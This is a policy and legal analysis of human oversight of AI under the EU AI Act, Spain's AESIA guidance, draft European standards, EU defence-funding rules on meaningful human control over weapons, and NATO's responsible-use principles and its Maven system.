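Article 6(3) exempts listed systems from these duties if they pose no significant risk, which can be the case where a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, putting a person between the software and the decision does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, and even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

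An AI tool that ranks job applicants does not stop being high-risk because a recruiter can overturn its ranking. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output. If that ability exempted a system, every system that complied with Article 14 would stop being subject to it.

Human review matters in one narrow part of the exemption, which can cover software that detects deviations from earlier decisions, provided the software is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. For example, a program might flag, after the interviews, that one manager grades far more harshly than her colleagues. The ranking tool seems clearly to profile applicants by evaluating their personal data. If so, it cannot rely on any part of the exemption, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk.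 A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before the sale, and authorities can ask to see them.

### Spain's advice to firms

Firms can already prepare using a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. AESIA (2025) developed it in a pilot programme with companies, technical advisers and likely future regulators. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the EU had amended the Act. It applies Article 14 to two hypothetical cases: an insulin pump whose doses a doctor checks and a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive.

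AESIA's most unusual suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. The insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training, always in a test environment so that nobody acts on a deliberate error. AESIA does not set a pass mark. The results would be better evidence of an overseer's ability than a training certificate, although people who know they are being tested probably check more carefully than they would in normal use.

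AESIA also recommends that a person usually validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. It advises against letting the system act first and having a person review the results later, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. This goes further than Article 14, which does not require anyone to approve each output. It also takes a lot of staff time. An official who spends three minutes on each of 2,000 aid applications needs 100 working hours, and if the office does not pay for those hours, she will end up approving applications without properly reviewing them.

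Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, AESIA wants a mechanism that can deactivate the system immediately. It also wants the system to record both its proposal and the person's final decision. The office can use these records to calculate the override rate, which is the share of outputs that the overseer rejects or changes. If the official changed none of the 2,000 proposals, either the system is excellent or she is not reading them. A forced-error test could help the office find out which.

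### The European standard on oversight

AESIA wrote its guide to fill the gap until European standards are ready. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these at the Commission's request through a joint committee, JTC 21. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do can gain a strong legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. Once the Official Journal of the EU has published a reference to the standard, authorities must presume that a system that conforms to it meets the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *draft standardisation request for the AI Act* says this presumption applies to Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them.

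A provider that followed such a standard on oversight would not have to prove from scratch that its stop button was good enough. An authority that disagreed would have to show why. The presumption does not help firms that use the tool, because their duties are set out in Article 26, outside Articles 9 to 15. It arises only after the European Commission has checked that the finished standard accurately reflects the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains.

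The standard on oversight is still a draft. In its December 2025 guide, AESIA expected prEN 18229-1 to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, that part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging. Oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body DIN published as a draft on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. According to the British standards body BSI's notice, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

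The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) takes up several questions that Article 14 leaves open.

| Question | Heading in the draft |
|---|---|
| How quickly must the overseer be able to react? | "Reaction timeframe" |
| What if nobody could react in time? | "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" |
| How much risk may the provider leave to the deployer's own measures? | "Limitations on residual risk" |
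| Is a warning about automation bias enough? | "Testing for automation bias" |
| How independent must the two people who check a biometric match be? | "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" |

The clauses under these headings could be strict or lenient, and the committee can still change them. If the clause on automation bias requires real tests, it would resolve the concern that providers will only put a warning in the manual.

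The draft also sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. For the ranking tool, these might be a weekly review of a sample of rejected applications, an alert when the gap between selection rates for men and women widens, and a person who watches the tool while it runs. If the final standard accepts retrospective review alone for some high-risk systems, a provider could use an arrangement that AESIA advises against and still gain the presumption of conformity.

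CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the work. A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. Under an exceptional measure (CEN and CENELEC, 2025), they skip the vote if the enquiry is positive and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The first edition may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

A draft can also fail at the enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that prEN 18286, the standard on quality management, did not win the required approval in the enquiry that closed in January 2026. The draft on risk management entered its enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a publication date of 30 March 2027. The oversight draft came out three months later, so at the same pace it would be published around the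 end of June 2027. That would leave about five months for the Commission's review and for providers to adapt their products. The amended Act does not postpone the December date if the standards are late. It requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Article 26 but sets no deadline for them.

### How effective is "effective"?

Suppose the firm runs a forced-error test and the recruiter catches 14 of 20 planted mistakes. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a threshold for deciding whether 70% counts as effective oversight. Critics see this as a serious gap, because a duty without a threshold is easy to meet on paper. An authority can check that the firm appointed an overseer and trained her, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls these steps a poor proxy for her ability to override the system.

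A longer checklist would not solve the problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists are simple to use but may do little to reduce risk. They could also grow without end, since there is always another item to add, such as a required skill or a maximum shift length. It is also unclear how often to repeat the assessment. A recruiter who caught 14 mistakes in her first week might catch far fewer after a year with a tool that is usually right.

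Defenders of the Act can reply that no single number would suit every system. A doctor who misses three in ten wrong insulin doses is dangerous, but a recruiter may still make a shortlist much fairer than the tool would alone, even after missing three in ten bad rankings. They can argue that thresholds therefore belong in technical standards and each system's risk assessment. Article 9 is consistent with this, since it requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds set beforehand and suited to the system's purpose.

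This is a good reason to keep a number out of the law, but it leaves the choice of threshold largely to the provider. For recruitment tools and most other Annex III systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, so no outside body has to check the threshold before the sale. A standard could partly address this without setting one pass mark for everybody. It could specify how many errors to plant, which kind of users to test and how often to repeat the test, and require the provider to put the result in the instructions. The firm would then know before buying the tool that recruiters like its own had missed six of twenty planted errors.

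## The AI Act's military exclusion and the control condition in EU defence funding

The AI Act covers a recruiter's ranking tool but not a military program that marks a truck as a rocket launcher. Article 2(3) excludes military systems from the whole Act, so no authority can use Article 14 to demand a better screen for the officer using the program or more time for her decision. EU law deals with human control over weapons in its defence funding rules, which determine only what the EU will pay for.

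### Why the purpose counts

Under the 2024 wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" means that a system with even one civilian purpose falls under the Act, while "in so far" means that the same software can be excluded in one use and covered in another.

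The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private contractor that flies surveillance drones for an army is outside the Act, while an army that used the ranking tool to hire a bookkeeper would struggle to argue that its purpose was military. If the exclusion depended on the user, the army's hiring software would be exempt, and the contractor would have to follow rules that soldiers doing the same work would not. The exclusion also covers systems not sold in the EU if their output is used there only for the excluded purposes, such as a foreign image-analysis service that sends its results to a European army.

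The reasons for the exclusion are in *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, which the same firm reproduces. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. This one cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military systems, it also cites the treaty's chapter on common defence policy and calls public international law a more appropriate framework where armies use lethal force. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that member states have traditionally kept defence, including military research, under national control. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, likewise excluded national defence matters from its 2024 convention on AI and human rights.

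### One drone system, four situations

Suppose a company makes software that finds people and vehicles in drone video and draws a box around each for the operator. The company's duties depend on the purpose it sells the software for, and the users' duties depend on what they do with it.

| Who gets the software | Does Article 14 apply? | Must the user assign competent overseers under Article 26? |
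|---|---|---|
| Border police only | Yes, if it detects people | Yes, if it detects people |
| Army only | No | No |
| Both, as one product | Yes, if it detects people | The police must, the army need not |
| Army, which later lends it to the border police | Yes, for the police's use | The police must |

The Act covers the sale to the police because border control is not a military purpose. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which under Annex III include those that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people. The company would therefore have to give the operator a way to notice missed people and false detections, disregard a box and stop the software. If the software found only boats and lorries, it would probably not be high-risk under that entry, so Article 14 would not apply, though other parts of the Act might.

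If the company already sells the software to the police when these duties start, the later 2030 deadline for public authorities' existing systems applies.

The army might receive the same code, but the company can remove the stop button without breaching the Act if it supplies the code only for reconnaissance and targeting. The army still has to obey the laws of war, and many states must also review the legality of new weapons before using them. But states carry out these reviews themselves, and no outside market authority checks the operator's display.

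When the company sells one product for both military and police use, the product falls within the Act under recital 24, and the provider must make it comply. The army then gets a system designed for human oversight, although military use remains excluded. To avoid this, the company could presumably sell a separate military version. It would then have to maintain two products, but only the police version would need to meet Article 14.

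Lending military systems to civilian users causes the most trouble. Under recital 24, a military system comes under the Act when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, and whoever uses it that way must ensure that it complies. If the army lends the border police ten drones for three weeks, the police become responsible for a display they did not design, and the documents that explain its error rate may be classified. If the software hides weak detections and offers no way to inspect them, the police are unlikely to fix this before they have to return the drones, so on a strict reading they should not fly them.

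Article 46 of the Act allows a national authority to approve a high-risk system for exceptional reasons, such as public safety, before the usual conformity assessment is finished, but only if the authority concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. But Article 14 would probably not apply if a fire brigade borrowed the same drones to look for people on roofs after a flood, because Annex III does not list that use.

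### National security and public security

Critics object most to the words "national security". *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could bring it into line. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The case concerned a British scheme that required telecoms companies to give customers' communications data to intelligence agencies.

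This argument may not succeed in court. The 2020 case was about existing privacy rules, and lawmakers are normally free to give a new law a narrow scope. The post's practical objection is harder to answer. National security, which the Act excludes, is difficult to separate from public security, which it covers. A drone that looks for smugglers at the border serves public security, but on the same flight it may look for saboteurs sent by a neighbouring state, and the operator's screen looks the same for both. An interior ministry could avoid Article 14 by calling the whole operation national security, and the people filmed would probably never find out.

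The word "exclusively" should prevent this, because a flight with both purposes does not serve national security alone. But that safeguard works only if someone outside the ministry can find out what the flight was for, and security services rarely disclose this.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) criticised a draft of the exclusion for not making clear whether it covered systems that a private firm develops on its own initiative to sell to armies. The final text covers them. ECNL also asked whether the exclusion would extend to military work that needs no lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The article does not mention lethal force, so a peacekeeping patrol probably qualifies as military. But Recital 24 treats humanitarian purposes as civilian, so an army that used the drone software to plan food deliveries could fall under the Act for that task.

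### "Meaningful human control" as a condition for money

The EU wrote "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate, into law in 2021, three years before it adopted the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) set up the European Defence Fund, which has about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Under Article 10(6), the fund may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons unless "meaningful human control" is possible over "selection and engagement decisions when carrying out strikes against humans". Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a policy note edited by the campaign group Article 36, calls the regulation the first legally binding act at the international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

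The Parliament had failed to get such a rule into the fund's predecessor, a €500 million programme. According to EUobserver, negotiators in May 2018 dropped an amendment that would have excluded fully autonomous weapons, cluster munitions and landmines. They accepted a narrower exclusion for the new fund in February 2019. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *No killer robots for European Defence Fund* (2019) welcomed that deal on the grounds that refusing to invest in such weapons helps to stigmatise them.

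The condition requires only the possibility of control. Suppose an armed drone has one mode in which an operator approves each target and another in which it fires by itself. Its makers could argue that the first mode makes control possible, even if the army always uses the second. The phrase "when carrying out strikes" supports a stricter reading, that control must be possible whenever the drone strikes a person. The second mode would then make the project ineligible. The stricter reading is better, since otherwise an approval button that nobody used would satisfy the condition.

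The condition covers both "selection and engagement", so an operator who can stop a shot but has no influence over which people the drone selects does not have enough control. The regulation does not specify how much time or information the operator needs, and its 24 definitions include neither "meaningful human control" nor "lethal autonomous weapon". It is therefore unclear whether an officer with four seconds to approve a strike would meet the condition.

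The condition also covers only strikes against humans. A drone that destroys empty radar stations is eligible even if nobody controls its choice of targets. A drone that attacks tanks is a harder case because it aims at the vehicle but kills the crew. This would most naturally count as a strike against humans, though a manufacturer could argue otherwise. It is also unclear whether "development" includes early research. Elsewhere the regulation distinguishes research from development and gives each its own budget, so a consortium could claim that a laboratory study of how drones choose human targets is not yet development of a weapon.

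The EU may still fund early warning systems and countermeasures "for defensive purposes". A missile shield that hits only missiles would be eligible without this exception because it does not strike humans. The exception matters for countermeasures that can kill people, such as an air-defence system that may shoot down a crewed aircraft. The regulation does not define "defensive purposes", so a consortium might use the exception for an automatic gun that guards a base against intruders. That would stretch the word "countermeasures", but the text does not clearly rule it out.

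A weapon that fails the condition is still legal, and member states can develop it with their own money. They may have to pay much of a prototype's cost anyway, because the fund normally covers at most 20% of eligible costs, or up to 55% with bonuses. A small country might give up a prototype that loses EU support, but a large one could carry on.

Article 10(6) separately bars funding for products that international law prohibits. According to a recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, eligibility should also follow developments in international law. A treaty ban on certain autonomous weapons could therefore narrow what the fund supports without changing the human control condition.

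### How the Commission screens applicants

Under Article 7 of the EU regulation, companies applying for funding first write an ethics self-assessment. The Commission uses it to screen each proposal for serious ethical issues before signing a funding agreement, and can order a fuller assessment if it finds any. Independent experts help with both steps, and some should have recognised expertise in defence ethics. The Commission must reject ethically unacceptable proposals, and it writes any conditions for sensitive work into the funding agreement.

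The European Commission (2020) told the Parliament that, in the predecessor programme, an evaluation committee verified that proposals respected international humanitarian law. Compliance with that law is a separate question from human control, because a proposed weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians, as the law requires, and still give the operator no part in the decision to fire.

Campaigners doubt that the screening is rigorous. ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups that oppose the arms trade, describes the self-assessments as basically a box-ticking exercise and finds it suspicious that the Commission excluded no companies from the fund's 2021 call. The lack of exclusions is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because these exclusions come from the EU's general financial rules and companies may not have proposed any weapon that breaks the condition. But ENAAT is right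 to worry that applicants supply the information themselves, since a consortium that wants the money has an incentive to overstate its operator's role.

Timing is also a problem because the Commission screens a proposal before the funded work starts, when it may have only a description of how an operator will approve targets. Whether the operator can approve them in the time available depends on interface details that engineers may settle years later. The Commission could use the funding agreement to require a test with real operators before the final payment. Article 7 allows it to set conditions for sensitive work but does not require such a test.

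### Newer defence programmes

The condition has stayed in place through several changes to the fund. The latest are in a compromise text attached to the Council of the European Union's *Offer letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). That text, which appears to have since become law as Regulation (EU) 2026/2382, allows the fund to pay for tests in Ukraine under realistic operational conditions but does not change the ethics screening or the condition on human control.

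The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) words its funding condition differently. The programme supports joint purchases and arms production with a budget of €1.2 billion and has been in force since 30 December 2025, according to Gleiss Lutz's *EDIP takes force*. The European Union's *EDIP Regulation* (2025) bars funding for lethal autonomous systems if they work "outside a responsible chain of human command and control", or if nobody could use them lawfully under humanitarian law. The chain-of-command wording resembles that of the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states endorsed in 2019.

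The EDIP rule is broader than the Defence Fund's in that it is not limited to development or to strikes against humans and has no exception for defensive systems, but its standard of control seems much weaker. A commander might, for example, send a drone to search a valley for an hour and let it decide by itself which armed people to attack. Nobody would control its selection or engagement decisions, so the Defence Fund could not pay for its development. But the commander gave an order, answers to her superiors and belongs to a chain of command, which may be enough for EDIP. The humanitarian-law test would exclude the drone only if it *cannot* be used lawfully, and its maker could argue that it can be, in a remote valley where the only people are enemy soldiers.

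The programmes' purposes do not fully explain the difference. The Defence Fund pays for new weapons and EDIP mainly for making and buying existing ones, but EDIP can also fund innovation projects that include prototypes and tests. A company whose weapon failed the stricter condition might therefore get EU funding under the looser one.

In October 2026 the EU adopted AGILE, a programme for small defence companies. The preamble in Europalov's *EUs program for smidig og rask forsvarsinnovasjon (AGILE)* (2026) cites autonomous drones among the lessons of the war in Ukraine and sets a goal of getting new products to armies within one to three years. AGILE has its own regulation, so the Defence Fund's condition does not automatically apply to it. The preamble also says that the names of the independent experts who help to evaluate proposals should stay secret. Secrecy may protect them from pressure,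 but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether any of them know about human control.

The Defence Fund runs only until the end of 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace it with a defence programme inside a larger European Competitiveness Fund and repeal the 2021 regulation. The condition would then apply to new projects only if lawmakers wrote it into the new rules.

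### What the European Parliament has asked for

The Parliament has gone further in its resolutions than in the funding laws it has passed. In 2018 it called for international negotiations on a binding ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. In a 2021 resolution on military and civilian AI, it again insisted that humans keep control over lethal weapons. According to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2025), the Parliament has called for military AI to be regulated and lethal autonomous weapons to be prohibited, while recognising that AI is strategically important for defence. A 2026 summary by the law firm CMS describes the Parliament's position more cautiously, as a call for strict limits on such weapons where they operate without meaningful human control.

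These resolutions do not bind the member states, which control their own armies and usually have to agree unanimously on EU foreign and defence policy. The Parliament has real power over funding programmes because it adopts them together with the Council, but it has accepted weaker wording in them. In 2021 it helped make meaningful human control a condition of the Defence Fund. On 25 November 2025 it approved EDIP, which requires a responsible chain of command (European Parliament, 2025).

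## NATO's Principles of Responsible Use for AI

Most EU member states also belong to NATO, an alliance of 32 European and North American countries, and have made promises through it about the military systems that the AI Act excludes. In October 2021, the allies endorsed six Principles of Responsible Use as part of NATO's first AI strategy. The principles apply to every type of AI in defence, from missile shields to software that orders spare parts.

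| Principle | What the allies and NATO commit to |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and keep human responsibility clear |
| Explainability and traceability | Make applications "appropriately understandable and transparent", and have procedures to review and validate them |
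| Reliability | Define explicit use cases, and test safety, security and robustness within them |
| Governability | Keep to the intended functions, and allow for human-machine interaction, for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for steps such as deactivation |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data |

Lawfulness gives the allies no new duties, because the strategy leaves their existing obligations as they were.

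### Responsibility, explainability and reliability

If an allied army adopts a program that marks a truck as a rocket launcher and recommends a strike, the principle of responsibility and accountability requires that a person be clearly responsible for its use, but NATO does not specify who. It could be the officer who approves the strike, her commander or the official who bought the program. An army could comply on paper by naming the officer in advance. But if she has only four seconds and one blurred picture, naming her settles who will be blamed without giving her enough time or information to judge the recommendation.

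The principle also does not specify when anyone has to exercise "judgment and care". A commander who chose the area and hours of a mission in advance could claim to have exercised both, even if nobody looked at the individual truck.

Different people need different explanations of an AI system. An officer using it needs to know what in the footage led it to label an object as it did, while an engineer needs to know how the model was trained. Traceability matters mostly after a strike, when investigators want to reconstruct which footage, software version and procedure led to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is a separate requirement that there be a person who understands the system and can answer for it, so a system with complete logs could still fail that condition.

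Reliability requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and tests within them. If engineers tested the truck program on desert footage, the results are weak evidence of how it will perform in a snowy forest, and an army that uses it there is operating outside the tested use case. The requirement helps a commander who relies on prior control. But reliability does not replace control, because a program that is right 99 times in 100 may give the officer no way to recognise the one error.

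### The three parts of governability

Governability is the NATO principle closest to the AI Act's human oversight requirement. It requires that AI systems be used for their intended functions, so an army should not let a program it approved for finding stranded vehicles be used to find targets. The system must also allow for appropriate human-machine interaction, for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for steps such as disengaging or deactivating it when it behaves in unintended ways.

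**Appropriate human-machine interaction.** "Interaction" is much broader than "control". The man who must fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on is interacting with a machine, so only the word "appropriate" could exclude him. For the truck program, a sensible reading would require a screen that shows the footage beside the label and indicates how certain the program is, a way to reject the recommendation, and enough time to do so. NATO lists none of these requirements. More interaction is not always better, since a crew that had to confirm every incoming missile might lose the ship.

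NATO's principles call for **the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences**. Someone must first write down which consequences the army intends, so that the results can be compared with them. The army then needs to see what is happening early enough to prevent harm. If the program mistakes farm trucks for launchers at dusk and officers learn a week later what they hit, they have detected the consequence but not avoided it. To avoid it, engineers could test the program at dusk before anyone uses it, or make it withhold recommendations in poor light. NATO does not say that a person must do the detecting, so an automatic monitor could count.

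The strategy does not define **disengagement** or **deactivation**. In ordinary military use, disengaging means breaking off an action, and deactivating means switching the system off. An army could disengage the truck program by removing its recommendations from the strike process while letting the program continue to record video. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive either command, so it needs abort conditions set beforehand. Unlike Article 14's stop function, NATO's wording does not require the system to halt in a safe state. A safe state may be hard to define in air defence, because a gun that shuts down during an attack leaves the ship exposed.

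The principle calls for deactivation when a system shows unintended *behaviour*, which is narrower than unintended consequences. If the program correctly marks a launcher that has families sheltering behind it, the program has behaved as its designers intended, and only the duty to detect and avoid unintended consequences clearly applies. Few people would object if the officer switched the program off anyway, but an army that designed the off switch only for malfunctions would have followed the text.

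### "Appropriate" instead of "meaningful"

NATO's public commitment is to "appropriate human-machine interaction". The terms "meaningful human control", "human control" and "human oversight" do not appear in the published summary of its 2021 AI strategy or in the published text of the 2024 revision. The unpublished full version of the 2021 strategy may contain more on the subject.

The word is useful because the right amount of human involvement varies between systems. A missile shield has seconds to react, while staff use a planning tool for weeks, so one fixed rule would suit one of them badly. The word also lets governments with different national policies sign the same text.

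The drawback is that two allies can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon and both comply with the principles. One might require an officer to confirm each target, while the other lets the weapon act without further approval once a commander has approved an area for an hour. The principles set no minimum level of human involvement, so an inquiry into a mistaken strike would find no threshold that either ally had failed to meet. An ally could argue that, for some weapons, switching them on is enough human interaction.

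Replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" would not settle how many seconds the officer needs, because "meaningful" has no agreed definition either. It would at least rule out the kind of control in the light bulb example, which "appropriate" does not clearly do. A NATO research group has a fuller working description of control, but it is not binding.

### Who has to follow the principles

The allies and NATO "commit" to the principles, but this is a political promise that no court can enforce, and NATO cannot fine an ally that ignores it. The strategy calls the principles a baseline and notes that some allies already had their own. To change how its officers use AI, an ally has to write the principles into its orders, contracts and test procedures, because repeating them in a policy paper is not enough.

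NATO's own headquarters and agencies (the "NATO Enterprise") have somewhat firmer duties. In 2021, NATO promised to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. But the allies own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, so this promise mainly covers the software that NATO's staff use.

On 13 October 2022, NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to the Board's founding document, NATO wanted it to produce practical toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once the Board has issued it, but allies may choose whether to use it.

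The plan's design limits what it could do for human control. The certification is a "process standard", which would normally examine how a team builds and manages a system. Unless the standard also required tests with users, the truck program could pass even if officers approved every recommendation unread. Project leaders also assess their own adherence to the principles, and they usually want their projects to go ahead. Under its founding document, the Board must not raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". A minimum review time for each target would slow operations, so someone could call it an unnecessary barrier.

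### The certification standard

The Board began work on the standard in February 2023. NATO (2023) expected it by the end of that year and said it would translate governability, traceability and reliability into "concrete checks and balances". In May 2024, the NATO headquarters presentation *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024) still listed writing standards and toolkits among the Board's aims and did not mention a finished standard. The revised strategy of July 2024 does not mention the Board. NATO may have a version of the standard for internal use, but it does not appear to have published one.

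The nearest thing NATO has published is a Data Quality Framework, which NATO (2025) says supports the principles but does not attribute to the Board. The framework sets measurable indicators for data, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness, which can matter a great deal to an overseer. For example, an image that correctly showed a launcher yesterday is dangerous if a farm truck now stands in the same place. The framework does not cover what the overseer can do once she has good data.

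### The principles applied to a product

"Applying Responsible AI Principles into Military AI Products and Services" (Street and Bjelogrlic 2024), a chapter in the book *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, describes such checks in more detail. Street and Bjelogrlic are NATO developers who worked at the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which supplies the alliance's information systems, but they write in a personal capacity. They describe a general method without applying it to a specific product from start to finish, so the truck program serves as an illustration here.

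The team would first assess risk. Street and Bjelogrlic ask what happens when the AI is wrong and how central its task is to the organisation. A tool that collects public information for someone to read carries less risk than a missile defence tool that triggers a physical response. The truck program falls between these, but its mistakes can kill people, so it should probably go in a high tier. The team would also consider whether an error could spread to other systems. If the false label "launcher" passes to another ally's computer without the accompanying doubts, the next officer may take it as fact.

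The team then assigns roles. The commander defines what the program has to do. A model owner is accountable for its performance and its adherence to the principles, and the developers carry out the checks. In higher tiers, a qualified outsider may need to review their work. These roles supply some of the detail missing from NATO's principle of responsibility. The officer is listed only as a "user", and the list gives her no duties and makes nobody responsible for giving her enough time.

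Most of the checks concern data and models. Developers would look for gaps in the training footage, such as too few farm trucks or no winter scenes. They would measure performance separately on different parts of the data, because a program that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time at dusk. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result, could show that the program was reacting to tyre tracks and ignoring the vehicle. Street and Bjelogrlic warn that explanations of complex models usually only approximate how the models work, so the officer could not treat such a map as proof. The team would keep monitoring the program after deployment, since the enemy may start to disguise its launchers and make old test results unreliable.

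Each check can be required, recommended or unnecessary, depending on the risk tier. The development team decides which checks a project needs, and it may skip one that does not apply or is not feasible if it documents why. This allowance is reasonable for a spare-parts program but a serious weakness for the truck program, because if nobody can feasibly test how the truck program performs at dusk, perhaps nobody should use it then. Street and Bjelogrlic acknowledge that following the process does not guarantee that a team will find every problem.

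The chapter explains governability as careful management and monitoring, with the option to roll a system back. If an update caused the program to misclassify tractors as launchers, the team could restore last week's version. That gives the developers control over the software, but the officer still has only four seconds. The method does require that the whole system be understandable and usable for her, but the chapter does not specify a test for this.

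### Testing in the 2024 revision

The allies revised the strategy in July 2024 and kept the six principles. For human control, the most useful addition is a plan for shared testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NATO does not define these terms, but engineers commonly make roughly these distinctions. A team tests the truck program by running it on footage and evaluates it by judging whether the results are good enough for the mission. The team verifies that the program meets its written specification and validates that it does what officers need in realistic conditions. Validation matters most for control, because officers can misread the screen of a program that meets its specification.

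NATO wants to build "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing system, using test centres linked to DIANA, its defence innovation programme. The revised strategy says these centres need to be able to determine whether people can use an application safely and in line with the principles. They can test it under varied "technological, procedural and operational conditions". Staffing and time limits are procedural conditions, so a centre could run the truck program with one officer who has four seconds, then with two officers who have five minutes, and compare how many farm trucks each arrangement lets through.

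But the centre would still need a pass mark, and the word "appropriate" does not define one. The strategy also does not forbid an ally from using a system that failed its tests. Its most measurable commitments are about adoption, with the allies to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI through NATO's defence planning process. It is less definite about responsibility than the 2021 strategy. It lists accountability in human-machine teams among the issues that merit attention, which suggests that the allies had not settled who is responsible for a joint mistake.

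General-purpose AI makes the reliability principle harder to apply. The same large language model can summarise reports and suggest targets. If these are separate use cases, each needs its own tests. Those tests take time, but the revised strategy calls it vital to use technologies such as generative AI as soon as possible, and in July 2026 the allies stated in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) that they were "adopting powerful AI models".

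### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO bought a system of this kind in March 2025. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and runs AI models on it, including large language models. NATO's military headquarters use it for intelligence, planning and targeting. The principles should apply to Maven even though NATO did not develop it, because the 2021 commitment also covers applications that NATO considers deploying.

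NCIA's announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), says that commanders can use AI "safely and securely". It does not mention human control, the six principles or the risk assessment that NATO had promised to carry out before deploying AI. NATO may have carried out the assessment and kept it secret. The announcement reports that the purchase took only six months and was one of the fastest in NATO's history.

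In June 2026 Maven reached "full technical operational capability", according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared it for the classified network. That approval took a year, while similar approvals on American networks can take 18 months, according to *Coalition Operations*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Security accreditation concerns the protection of the network and its data, so it does not show that an officer will notice when Maven marks the wrong target.

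Whether faster software leaves people more or less time depends on how a headquarters uses it. If Maven collects in one minute what used to take an hour, staff could spend the 59 minutes saved checking the information or attacking more targets. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) cites reports that the American version helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate is little evidence of how much control people had without knowing how many officers approved strikes and how long the targets had been studied. A single officer approving them all at that pace would be alarming, but ten working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each target, and planners may have studied many of the targets long before.

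Officers in charge of the rollout have said more about the human role than NATO has in its announcements. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of the task force that runs Maven, said that machines have to pass data directly to each other to reduce delays, and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping "some agency" to change the outcome of a fight that is going badly. He seems to be describing a person on the loop, who perhaps watches the battle as a whole rather than each attack. This is one officer's view of future warfare, not NATO policy. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of another NATO headquarters, was more cautious. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that he wants AI to improve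 decisions under clear constraints and thinks NATO is only "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven can do.

One feature of Maven does work as prior control. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can tag the image to keep it out of the targeting process, so an officer cannot use it there by mistake. Lubecke described this as a way to respect the wishes of the country that owns the data. NATO could presumably use the same technique to keep out old or poor images, which would help the officer more than a warning in a manual.

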